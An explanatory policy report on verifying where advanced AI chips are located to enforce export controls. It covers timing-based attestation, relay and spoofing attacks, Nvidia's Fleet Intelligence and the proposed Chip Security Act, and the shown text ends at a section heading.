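# Relay and spoofing attacks as a test of hardware location attestation

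## What hardware location attestation is, and how it can be deceived

Hardware location attestation is a check in which a computing device helps to prove where it is. The device uses a secret key in its hardware to show its identity, and other evidence ties that identity to a place. The most important devices here are advanced AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Governments have begun to regulate where these chips may go, but the chips are small, expensive and usable in any country with electricity.

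Two older fields offer a public record of the same problem. A contactless payment card or car key is assumed to be close to its reader, and a satellite navigation receiver's signals are assumed to come straight from satellites. Thieves and researchers have defeated cards and keys by relaying their signals over a distance, and states have misled navigation receivers with forged signals. The record of which defences failed and which held is a fair test for claims about chips, especially where the opponent is a state adversary, meaning a government, or a body it backs, with laboratories, networks and time to work on evasion.

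### Why anyone wants to know where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips, above all to China. These restrictions take effect when the seller ships the chips and have much less force afterwards. A buyer in a permitted country can resell the chips, or may be a front for somebody else. Moving a chip from its authorised destination to a forbidden one is called diversion. US prosecutors have brought cases against rings that allegedly tried to get more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story.

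*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from the premise that export officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where chips are running. It distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world, with no prior idea of where it might be, from confirming only that a chip is outside the restricted countries. Export control needs the second task, which is much easier and for which country-level precision may be enough.

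Location attestation also doesn't show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent time on a chip that is legally in Malaysia, and no location check would detect it. The US Commerce Department issued separate rules on such remote access in November 2026.

### Why a valid answer shows which key replied, but not where it is

Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity or state. The chipmaker gives each chip a secret number, the device key, which the chip uses to sign messages as itself. A matching public key lets anyone check these signatures without being able to produce them. The verifier is the party that checks them, and might be the chipmaker, an auditor or a regulator. The holder is whoever physically possesses the chip, honestly or not.

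The verifier first sends the chip a challenge containing a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The chip uses its device key to sign the nonce together with measurements of its own state, such as a digital fingerprint of its firmware. The verifier then checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. In Nvidia's version, as the company described it in May 2026, the chip signs its measurements at run time, and a remote Nvidia service passes or fails the chip by comparing them with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware.

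The nonce is meant to stop a holder from recording a good answer and playing it back later. Intel runs a service that collects such proofs from GPUs, and warns its users that the nonce can expire if the reply takes too long. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* documentation describes a similar precaution for the certificates behind the reference values, in which a matching nonce shows that a report on a certificate's status is fresh. Both measures guard against stale answers, but neither shows how far away the GPU is.

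Nothing in this exchange depends on where the chip is. The chip computes the signature from the key, the nonce and the measurements, so the signature is equally valid whether the chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen. Any number of intermediaries can relay it to the verifier. Having the chip sign a statement of its position would not help, because the signature would show only that the chip had signed the statement. A chip that had been fed a false position would still produce a valid signature.

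Mobile phones illustrate the difference between identifying a device and locating it. IAPS cites the registers that networks use to block stolen handsets. Each phone has a unique number, which the network checks against a blocklist, and a phone on the list cannot register. The number identifies the handset, but the network has to determine its location some other way, for instance from the masts within range. Location attestation for chips likewise needs evidence of the chip's location, linked to evidence of its identity.

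### Four kinds of location evidence

The simplest source of location information is a label that the data centre's operator writes into the machine's hardware. Later attestations confirm that the label has not changed. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a proof of concept of this type for cloud customers who want their work to stay on servers in a particular country. The label is stored in a tamper-resistant security module on the server, and management software reads the label before assigning work to the machine. This suits the case NIST designed for, in which the customer trusts the operator but worries that work may end up on the wrong server. It offers little protection against a dishonest operator, who can move the server without changing its label.

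A device can also work out its own position from a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as GPS or Galileo, and report it. This is by far the most precise method in good conditions, but the receiver needs an unobstructed signal, which is hard to get inside a data centre. Civilian signals are also easy to imitate. IAPS estimates that forging GPS signals can cost as little as $200.

The third source is the network around the device, either its internet address or the Wi-Fi routers and phone masts within range. Video services use internet addresses to block films abroad, and many people have evaded these blocks. Network evidence costs little to collect because the infrastructure already exists, but nobody built it to withstand users who lie about their location. Using Wi-Fi or phone signals would also require an antenna on the chip.

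The last source is time. A landmark server, meaning a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and measures the time until the signed answer comes back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer cannot have come from far away. This method, called ping-based or delay-based location verification, probably needs no new hardware on the chip, but somebody has to set up and maintain secure landmark servers in the right places.

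IAPS thinks device-reported positions and network evidence are probably good enough for a holder who is very worried about getting caught, such as an international firm that depends on its standing with regulators. It recommends against relying on either alone if the holder has a moderate or strong reason to cheat. It prefers timing, but accepts that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the timing.

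### What a fast reply proves

The reasoning behind the timing method fits in one line. Let T be the round-trip time that the landmark server measures, t the time the chip spends processing the challenge, and v the speed of the signal. The signal was then in transit for T − t, and in that time it covered the distance d twice, once in each direction. So

d ≤ v(T − t)/2

Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows roughly 100 kilometres of distance.

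The sign is "less than or equal to" because cable detours, router queues and deliberate delays by the chip's holder can all increase T, which loosens the bound. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the device key is near the server, while a slow reply could come from a chip on another continent or from one in the next room with a bad connection. A holder can make a chip seem further away than it is, but a smuggler who wants a chip in China to pass for one in Singapore has to make it seem closer, which is harder.

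The verifier therefore learns something useful only if a landmark server is close to where the chip is supposed to be. The distance bound defines a circle around the server, and that circle must lie within permitted territory, or at least not overlap forbidden territory. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap.

The bound is valid only if the verifier sets v to the highest speed the signal could reach and subtracts no more for t than the shortest time the chip could need. The cautious choice is the speed of light in a vacuum and a processing time of zero, which always gives a true bound, but often one too large to be useful. Many practical methods tighten the estimate by assuming typical internet delays, but a holder can use a faster connection. IAPS gives the example of dark fibre, spare cable that a user can take over as a private line, which avoids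 the congestion and indirect routes of the public internet. The physical limit still holds on such a line, but an estimate based on typical delays may be wrong.

It must also be true that nothing else has the chip's key, because the formula gives a maximum distance to whatever produced the answer.

### Relay, spoofing and key copying

The deceptions that matter for chips all have familiar counterparts. In a relay attack, someone passes genuine messages between two distant devices so that they seem close together. Car thieves do this with keyless cars. One stands near the house where the key is, another stands near the car, and their equipment carries the signals between key and car until the car unlocks. The thieves don't have to break any code, because the real key gives the correct answers.

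Spoofing means sending forged signals or data so that a device or a verifier accepts a false position. A harmless example is a player in Leeds who installs an app that sends false coordinates to a location-based phone game so that their character can walk around Tokyo.

Key copying means extracting the secret from one device and putting it into another. A cloned office pass is an everyday example. The copy opens the door because the reader cannot distinguish it from the original, which can be at home.

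These attacks threaten some kinds of evidence more than others. The precision figures below are IAPS's estimates, except for the label, which IAPS does not cover.

| Evidence | Precision | What a dishonest holder would do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's label | Whatever the operator wrote | Move the machine and leave the label alone |
| Satellite position | About 3 to 100 metres | Spoof the signals, or the report made from them |
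| Surrounding network | About 50 to 500 metres in most urban areas, from masts and routers | Relay the traffic through a permitted place, or spoof the readings |
| Round-trip time | About 10 to 1,000 kilometres | Copy the key to a device near the landmark server, or beat the assumed delays |

Timing, the least precise method, is thus the hardest to fool. A relay alone does not defeat it, because the messages still have to travel to the real chip and back, and the measured time includes that trip. Copying the key defeats it completely, because a device with the copied key can sit beside the landmark server and answer immediately.

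### Locks and alarms

A verifier also has to decide what happens after a failed check. It can lock the chip, which disables it or cuts its performance until a check shows that it is in a permitted place. Or it can raise an alarm, which leaves the chip running and starts an investigation. IAPS compares the lock to the region coding of printer cartridges, and mentions a milder form that would slow data exchange between chips until the owner explains the failed check. Under the alarm approach it describes, regulators would focus their inspections on chips with suspicious records, such as a chip that has stopped reporting, one that reports a location in the middle of the Pacific, or one whose usual reply time suddenly changes.

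The difference between a lock and an alarm matters because the timing bound is one-sided. A slow reply has many innocent causes, so a lock that reacted to slow replies could shut down an honest data centre because a cable had failed. An alarm in the same situation would lead only to a few phone calls. A lock is also a hazard in itself, because whoever gains control of it can switch off other people's computers. China's cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia for questioning about possible backdoors, a step that Reuters, in The Star, linked to the American calls for location verification.

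Alarms have the opposite weakness, because a diverted chip keeps working. If it is already in a state-run facility in China, no American inspector will collect it. An alarm can still reveal the buyer or shipper through whom the chip was diverted, so that further shipments can be stopped. Locks and alarms also differ when a holder disconnects a chip from the network. A lock that requires regular proof of location would disable the chip, whereas an alarm would only add it to a list of chips to ask about.

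### What exists in December 2026: Fleet Intelligence

The most developed tool in use is Fleet Intelligence, software from Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. When Reuters revealed it in December 2025, an Nvidia official said it would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as well as other internet-based services can. In practice, that means indicating the country. Nvidia's announcement that month described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their GPU fleets. The company also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

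The service became generally available in 2026. An agent, a small program on the computer that hosts the GPUs, sends Nvidia data on their power, temperature, use and errors. It also runs the attestation described above, daily or on demand. The service can monitor three generations of chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but supports attestation on only the newer two. It therefore cannot verify the identity of the H200, a Hopper chip that the US government has been willing to license for China case by case.

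How Fleet Intelligence establishes location is less clear than the news coverage suggests. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system assesses location from server data and communication delays, which matches what the Nvidia official told Reuters a year earlier. Nvidia's technical account of May 2026 contains no timing check. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, machines appear in the inventory as "Unassigned" until the customer sorts them into "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. A compute zone is a label the operator chooses, which is the weakest kind of evidence if the operator is dishonest. The service may well measure delays in the background, but neither Nvidia document explains how it would turn them into a position, or whether an auditor would see a measured distance,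 which a regulator could use as evidence, or only the customer's own declaration.

Participation is ceasing to be voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool is free, and Nvidia says it now monitors more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, uses the tool's records in its audits, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*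 (2026). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check whether the chips are still there. The company did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover, according to Voltgrid News's *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

In the terms used above, Fleet Intelligence is an alarm. The agent can read data from the host machine but cannot change anything on it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that if Nvidia found some of its GPUs in China, it could not turn them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

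### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some check of this kind. A bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the original bill would have required chipmakers to build location verification technology into their chips before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is broader and would take effect more slowly.

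Rehman (2026), who notes that she has no legal training, quotes the main passages of that version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The listed examples include ping-based location verification and periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination. Commerce would choose among them, and one would be enough, so the law could take effect without requiring any chip to attest to its location. Rehman's own objection is to the word "periodic", because a holder who knows when the inspectors are coming can move things out of the way beforehand.

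The mechanism Commerce chose would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques already feasible on the day of enactment. Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more in which it "may" require them. The 2025 version gave Commerce one year for the assessment and used "shall" instead of "may".

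The bill's reporting duty addresses deception most directly. Companies would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, which explicitly includes spoofing. This threshold is sensible because the duty applies without proof that a chip is in China. The bill also bars kill switches and geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a set area), so the mechanism would alert the government to possible diversion but would not disable the chip. These alerts would be more useful with a central record of where each chip should be, as IAPS also argues, but the committee's text permits Commerce to keep one without requiring it.

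The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on the move to add three export-control measures to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version, and Cooper and Burke compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the measures needed in the negotiations, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell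 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. The same article describes the Chip Security Act's requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring". As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act is not yet law, and negotiators expect to release the final text of the defence bill within days.

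## The case that location checks can work

Supporters of location checks point to the number of chips already being smuggled. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two cutting-edge supercomputers. Such figures are very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported an estimate of 100,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Supporters argue that even a check some smugglers can evade would be an improvement when the authorities know so little.

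The more ambitious supporters of location checks want chips that stop working in the wrong place. Others would settle for an alert. The two proposals often appear together, but a shutdown mechanism must be far more secure than an alert system to be worth having.

### A chip that refuses to work

Advocates of location locks want governments to treat advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium, as a scarce physical ingredient that they can count and withhold. Unlike uranium, a chip can be designed to stop working for a thief. The chip would measure signal delays from several landmark servers to work out whether it is in a permitted country, and would shut down or slow itself if it is not. A related idea is an operating licence, under which the chip would stop working unless it regularly received a fresh cryptographic signature from its supplier, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen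 iPhone. Designers could also add seals and motion sensors so that the chip reacts if somebody opens it or carries it away.

An effective lock would work even in a data centre that no inspector could enter. It would also reduce demand for smuggled chips, because few buyers would pay tens of thousands of dollars for a chip that would soon switch off. Its advocates want to reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that still function, but do not promise perfect security. They would keep ordinary export controls alongside the lock, and they expect each new generation of chips to resist tampering better than the last.

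Much of this could be delivered as a firmware update, which is convenient, but a holder who can reinstall the old firmware can undo the update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, appear to have protection against such rollbacks, but that it is probably not secure enough and new chips could be needed. AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to location checks, also accepts that secure geofencing may require deeper changes to the chips than a simple location report would.

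One candidate for those deeper changes is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed addition to AI chips that includes a secure processor and would enforce agreed rules on how the chip is used. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a location check would use only a small part of this machinery, because it requires only a device that can reliably prove its identity. A FlexHEG would mainly help by giving the device key better physical protection. It could also make the check more private. The chip could time its own exchange with a landmark server, without necessarily identifying itself to the server, and then certify only that it was in an allowed area.

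*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to a chip that already had a FlexHEG would take less than a year. It also notes that a strong FlexHEG would make the location check unnecessary, since regulators could govern the chip remotely and trust that nobody had tampered with it. Location therefore matters most while chips cannot yet enforce rules on their own, which is also when a lock is least reliable.

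### Leads and higher costs

Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that location checks generate leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations and force smugglers to spend resources on getting around them. Feldgoise thinks having to spend those resources could deter some smuggling but considers the exact amount unknowable.

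A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at any of these sales. Erich Grunewald of IAPS described a typical case in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China, and the shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. An alarm from one chip in a large shipment could therefore be a valuable lead, because it could direct investigators to the firm that handled all the others before that firm disappears.

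The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now relies on trade records, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas visits. Feldgoise says BIS can't prevent all smuggling, so its realistic goal is to disrupt large smuggling rings. By that standard, a check can miss many chips and still be worth its cost. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) similarly write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a mechanism people can evade is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive.

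How well a location alarm deters smuggling depends on how much the smuggler minds being found out. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of adversary. "Minimally adversarial" holders, such as American technology companies, spend little on cheating and are keen to avoid discovery. "Covertly adversarial" ones, such as international shell companies, will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. "Openly adversarial" ones, such as hostile states and their intelligence agencies, will spend heavily and don't care whether anyone notices. Because an alarm only exposes cheating, it deters this last group least. It can still hurt the middlemen a state relies on for its chips, because they usually belong to the second group.

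Supporters also see location checks as a way to sell more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of the bill's critics, argues that without verification the United States has two bad choices. It can restrict sales to every country where smuggling is likely, which encourages those countries to turn to Chinese suppliers, or it can sell freely and tolerate the smuggling. Credible checks would allow sales to continue under supervision. IAPS likewise hopes that checks would reduce the need for export bans covering whole countries. This seems right, but it makes it more important that the checks work. If a government relaxed its sales rules because of checks that didn't work, more chips would be diverted than before.

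The Action Fund firmly favors using location checks as an alarm rather than a lock. It says the Chip Security Act forbids kill switches, but the text it quotes only bars reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or geofencing. Under that wording, the government could not demand either, though a chipmaker could still build one.

### Which methods passed CSET's test

Feldgoise wrote *Tracking AI Chips* with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They compared five categories of method:

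- physical inspections, in which someone visits the chips;
- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to the inspector;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools;
- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, evidence from the surrounding network, and ping-based verification.

CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. On a natural reading, this means that an outsider can confirm the result, the result is correct, a dishonest holder cannot easily fake it, and the verifier can run the check again later. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The other methods all failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means those two.

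Customers assign their own compute zones in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, so the zones look more like an inventory than a timing check. If BIS adopted CSET's criteria, Nvidia would probably have to show that a measured delay supported the zone each customer entered.

To choose between the two remaining methods, physical inspections and ping-based verification, the CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For each scenario, the team modelled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect, then compared detections per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform ping-based verification on this measure in any scenario.

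The team ran so many scenarios because nobody knows the true inputs, such as the scale of smuggling. A result that holds in all of them doesn't depend on choosing the right values within the ranges the team tried. The result is also plausible because each visit costs roughly the same and covers only one site, whereas a network of landmark servers can check every connected chip within range, day after day, for little more than it costs to check one.

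The ten million scenarios are simulated and include no observed smugglers. The measure also favours whichever method catches ordinary smugglers cheaply. If a state could beat the timing check for every chip in a building, the check would detect nothing there, however much was spent on it, and a visit might be the only way to find out. Feldgoise says ping-based verification has "serious limitations" and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

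### How IAPS rates the same methods

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods of checking chips' locations that the United States could put into practice within about a year. Their paper, which IAPS first published, rates six methods. "Novel" in the table means nobody yet uses the method to verify compliance with export controls, although existing technology or rules could support it.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Maturity |
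|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | Low | Not invasive | Relatively established |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Established |
| Remote video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Relatively established |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
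| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Novel |

The paper also rates four methods that examine the buyer or how the chips are used, such as stricter background checks on customers, and gives none of them more than "medium". So delay-based verification is the only one of the ten methods with high effectiveness and no intrusion.

IAPS and CSET agree about inspections and timing but seem to disagree about returning chips. Under the IAPS proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs (one study found a rate of about 0.45% a year), so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much.

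The strength of this method comes from random sampling. If a fraction f of a large customer's chips is missing and BIS requests n of them, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips were missing, 30 requests would find at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Running timing checks on more chips, by contrast, adds little, because a trick that works for one chip in a data centre will probably work for its neighbours too.

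CSET found that mail-in inspections were not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could send a replica, or attach the right serial number to a different chip. For on-site inspections, they suggest confirming a chip's identity by switching it on and having it attest. Doing the same at the embassy would expose a replica unless someone had copied the device key, and it might resolve much of the disagreement with CSET.

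### The price of a landmark network

IAPS estimates that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that the landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer breaks the network figure down into 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. A network aimed only at the countries where smuggling is most likely could be smaller and cheaper, and its operator could rent the servers from cloud companies.

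These costs are small compared with the value of the chips. The network would cost between $25 and $125 per chip per year if spread over 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia says it already monitors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the 140,000 chips thought to have reached China illegally in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. At the lower price, the most expensive version of the network costs as much per year as about 350 chips. This comparison is crude because it omits the cost of staff to investigate alarms, but the gap is large enough that the network would still be inexpensive relative to the chips even if these estimates were well off.

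The cost estimates are unsettled. In its 2024 paper, IAPS said that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is less than the cheapest network in the later estimates would cost for one year. The earlier estimate may assume a few rented servers near the main smuggling routes, whereas a global network needs hundreds.

Estimates of the time required also differ. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for Nvidia because the chips already contain the necessary hardware. IAPS has suggested that the system could be ready in as little as six months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible, but puts the time needed at two to four years.

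### What the H100 prototype showed

The evidence that the method works on real chips is a demonstration on Nvidia's H100, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as a successful prototype of a "rudimentary" version. According to Transformer, the landmarks were servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, which is part of the case for renting landmarks instead of building them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund mentions more than one working prototype on the H100. None of these accounts identifies the builder, reports how accurately the system located a chip, or describes any attempt to fool it.

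The prototype therefore supports only the claim that a chip already in wide use, the H100, can answer a timed, signed challenge from an ordinary rented server. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation for the H100's generation, Hopper, so the obstacle there appears to be Nvidia's service and not the chip. A demonstration by people who want the method to succeed cannot settle whether it would survive a hostile holder.

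A more demanding test is in preparation. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fit verification mechanisms to two servers, each with eight H100s, and let an independent team attack them. The team will test three claims, including one about where the computing takes place. The institute that hosts the servers will set the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance, and will publish the results even if the mechanisms fail. These conditions are important because Lucid has a commercial interest in a good result.

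### The limits that supporters concede

The most awkward limit of location checks as an anti-smuggling tool is that they cannot detect chips still in boxes. A chip can respond to a landmark server only after somebody has installed it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald accept that timing checks would not detect a diversion during shipping or storage, and according to Transformer, investigations have found that smuggling typically happens in transit. The check could reveal the diversion only later, when the chip responded from too far away or did not respond at all. A registry would help by showing which chips should have come online by then. But new chips can sit in a warehouse for innocent reasons, so a missing response would become suspicious only slowly, and a smuggler could use that time to close the shell company.

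Some chips can't be reached remotely because their data centres keep them off outside networks for security. For these, the Action Fund points to the bill's alternatives, such as on-site audits. Audits have weaknesses too. American prosecutors allege, for example, that one group of smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. Avellar and Grunewald also accept that an adversary could cheat the timing measurement, for instance by taking control of a landmark server.

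They propose combining methods. Timing checks would run continuously, video checks would periodically confirm the results, and inspectors would visit high-risk sites or investigate anomalies. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to draw on a wider range of information about each country. A location check has a similar weakness if it covers only chips that their owners have registered, because it then mostly confirms what honest owners have already declared.

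Someone also has to respond to every alarm. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would close the agency's resource gap. They would therefore give much of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. The government also has to want to know where the chips are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might not care for much longer.

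Supporters are confident in the security of the chip itself, up to a point. Petrie told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove, though the article notes that a motivated attacker with highly specialised tools might still try. IAPS thinks that combining timing checks with a registry would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state adversaries. To counter openly hostile states, it calls for "provably secure" software or hardware, a much higher standard than the inexpensive software it recommends adding now.

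## The case that a determined state will defeat them

Sceptics argue, and IAPS concedes, that the inexpensive software available today is not secure enough to stop an openly hostile state. The buyer that export controls are meant to stop may therefore be the one best able to defeat the check. Many sceptics add that a weak check does harm, because it creates a new vulnerability in honest customers' chips and gives foreign buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

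These objections concern feasibility, security and trade, and are easier to judge separately because a check that is easy to build could also be easy to fool, and a secure one could still put buyers off.

### Feasibility: building a check that works everywhere

The industry's best-known objection comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). John Neuffer, the association's head, said in March that its members oppose diversion but could not support "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "New" and "untested" were fair, since the main public evidence was a rudimentary prototype on the H100, with no published attempt to fool it. "Potentially infeasible" is a stronger charge, and whether it is true depends on what the mechanism has to achieve.

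*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis of the 2025 bill, lists the practical difficulties. AI chips have no network connection of their own. Many data centres sit behind firewalls, go online only occasionally, or stay offline for security. The largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't answer may be switched off. The "trusted server network" that would do the timing does not exist yet. Major design changes usually take two to three years, but the original bill allowed six months.

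Some of these difficulties have since shrunk. The committee's 2026 text allows a year and accepts on-site audits, and the H100 prototype used an existing chip and rented servers. But a diverted chip that never answers still looks the same as an honest company's idle one, so a verifier must either investigate many chips that are merely idle or ignore some that were diverted.

Cost is a weaker objection. Designing a leading-edge AI chip costs more than $500 million, while CSIS repeats the estimate of under $1 million for the firmware that location checks need. But in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon described a 2020 study he did on building location tracking into a microcontroller. He found that the work, which included using secure rooms for the final programming and testing, would raise the price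 from $2 to $5. That ruled it out for a cheap part, but even an increase many times larger would hardly matter on a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, doubts that location data would be worth having, because a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. He expects honest firms to spend their time reporting false alarms while smugglers keep hiding behind resellers and complex financing. He favors vetting customers, supervising resellers and monitoring cloud services instead.

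A rule about where chips may go can still be worth enforcing, even though it doesn't control their use. Vetting, one of his alternatives, also has a weakness that a measured delay lacks, because it depends heavily on what customers disclose about themselves, and shell companies exist to make those disclosures look respectable.

Industry groups also object to imposing a mandate before the technology has been reviewed. Transformer reported that in July 2025 several of them asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" first. CSIS wants NIST to lead such a review, partly to separate credible technology from the claims of start-ups. In June 2026 the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act drafted an amendment that would partly meet the groups' objection (Huizenga, 2026). Under it, the government would begin by assessing possible mechanisms, in consultation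 with the public, and developing incentives for the industry to adopt them.

### What Nvidia reportedly told a congressman

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, has most directly challenged the phrase "potentially infeasible." Foster designed several computer chips during an earlier career in science, according to Reuters. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the bill's requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this."

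Foster is the only source for this account. He says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. He also didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily.

Nvidia's public position has moved in the direction he describes. In October, MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. The company avoided the question and called diversion insignificant, according to *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). By the end of November it was making the tool compulsory for GPU rental companies outside the United States. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive said that the company had deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" and that no company could stop smuggling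 alone (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia is also pairing the software with physical checks, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026), so it evidently doesn't treat the software as sufficient.

The claim that location checks are "infeasible" is now hard to defend. Neuffer's word "untested" holds up better, because Foster's account doesn't settle whether a check would work against a hostile government. An engineer can truthfully say "of course we can do this" about a system that reports the country of every honest customer but misses every chip in a Chinese military laboratory.

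### Security: the checking system as a new target

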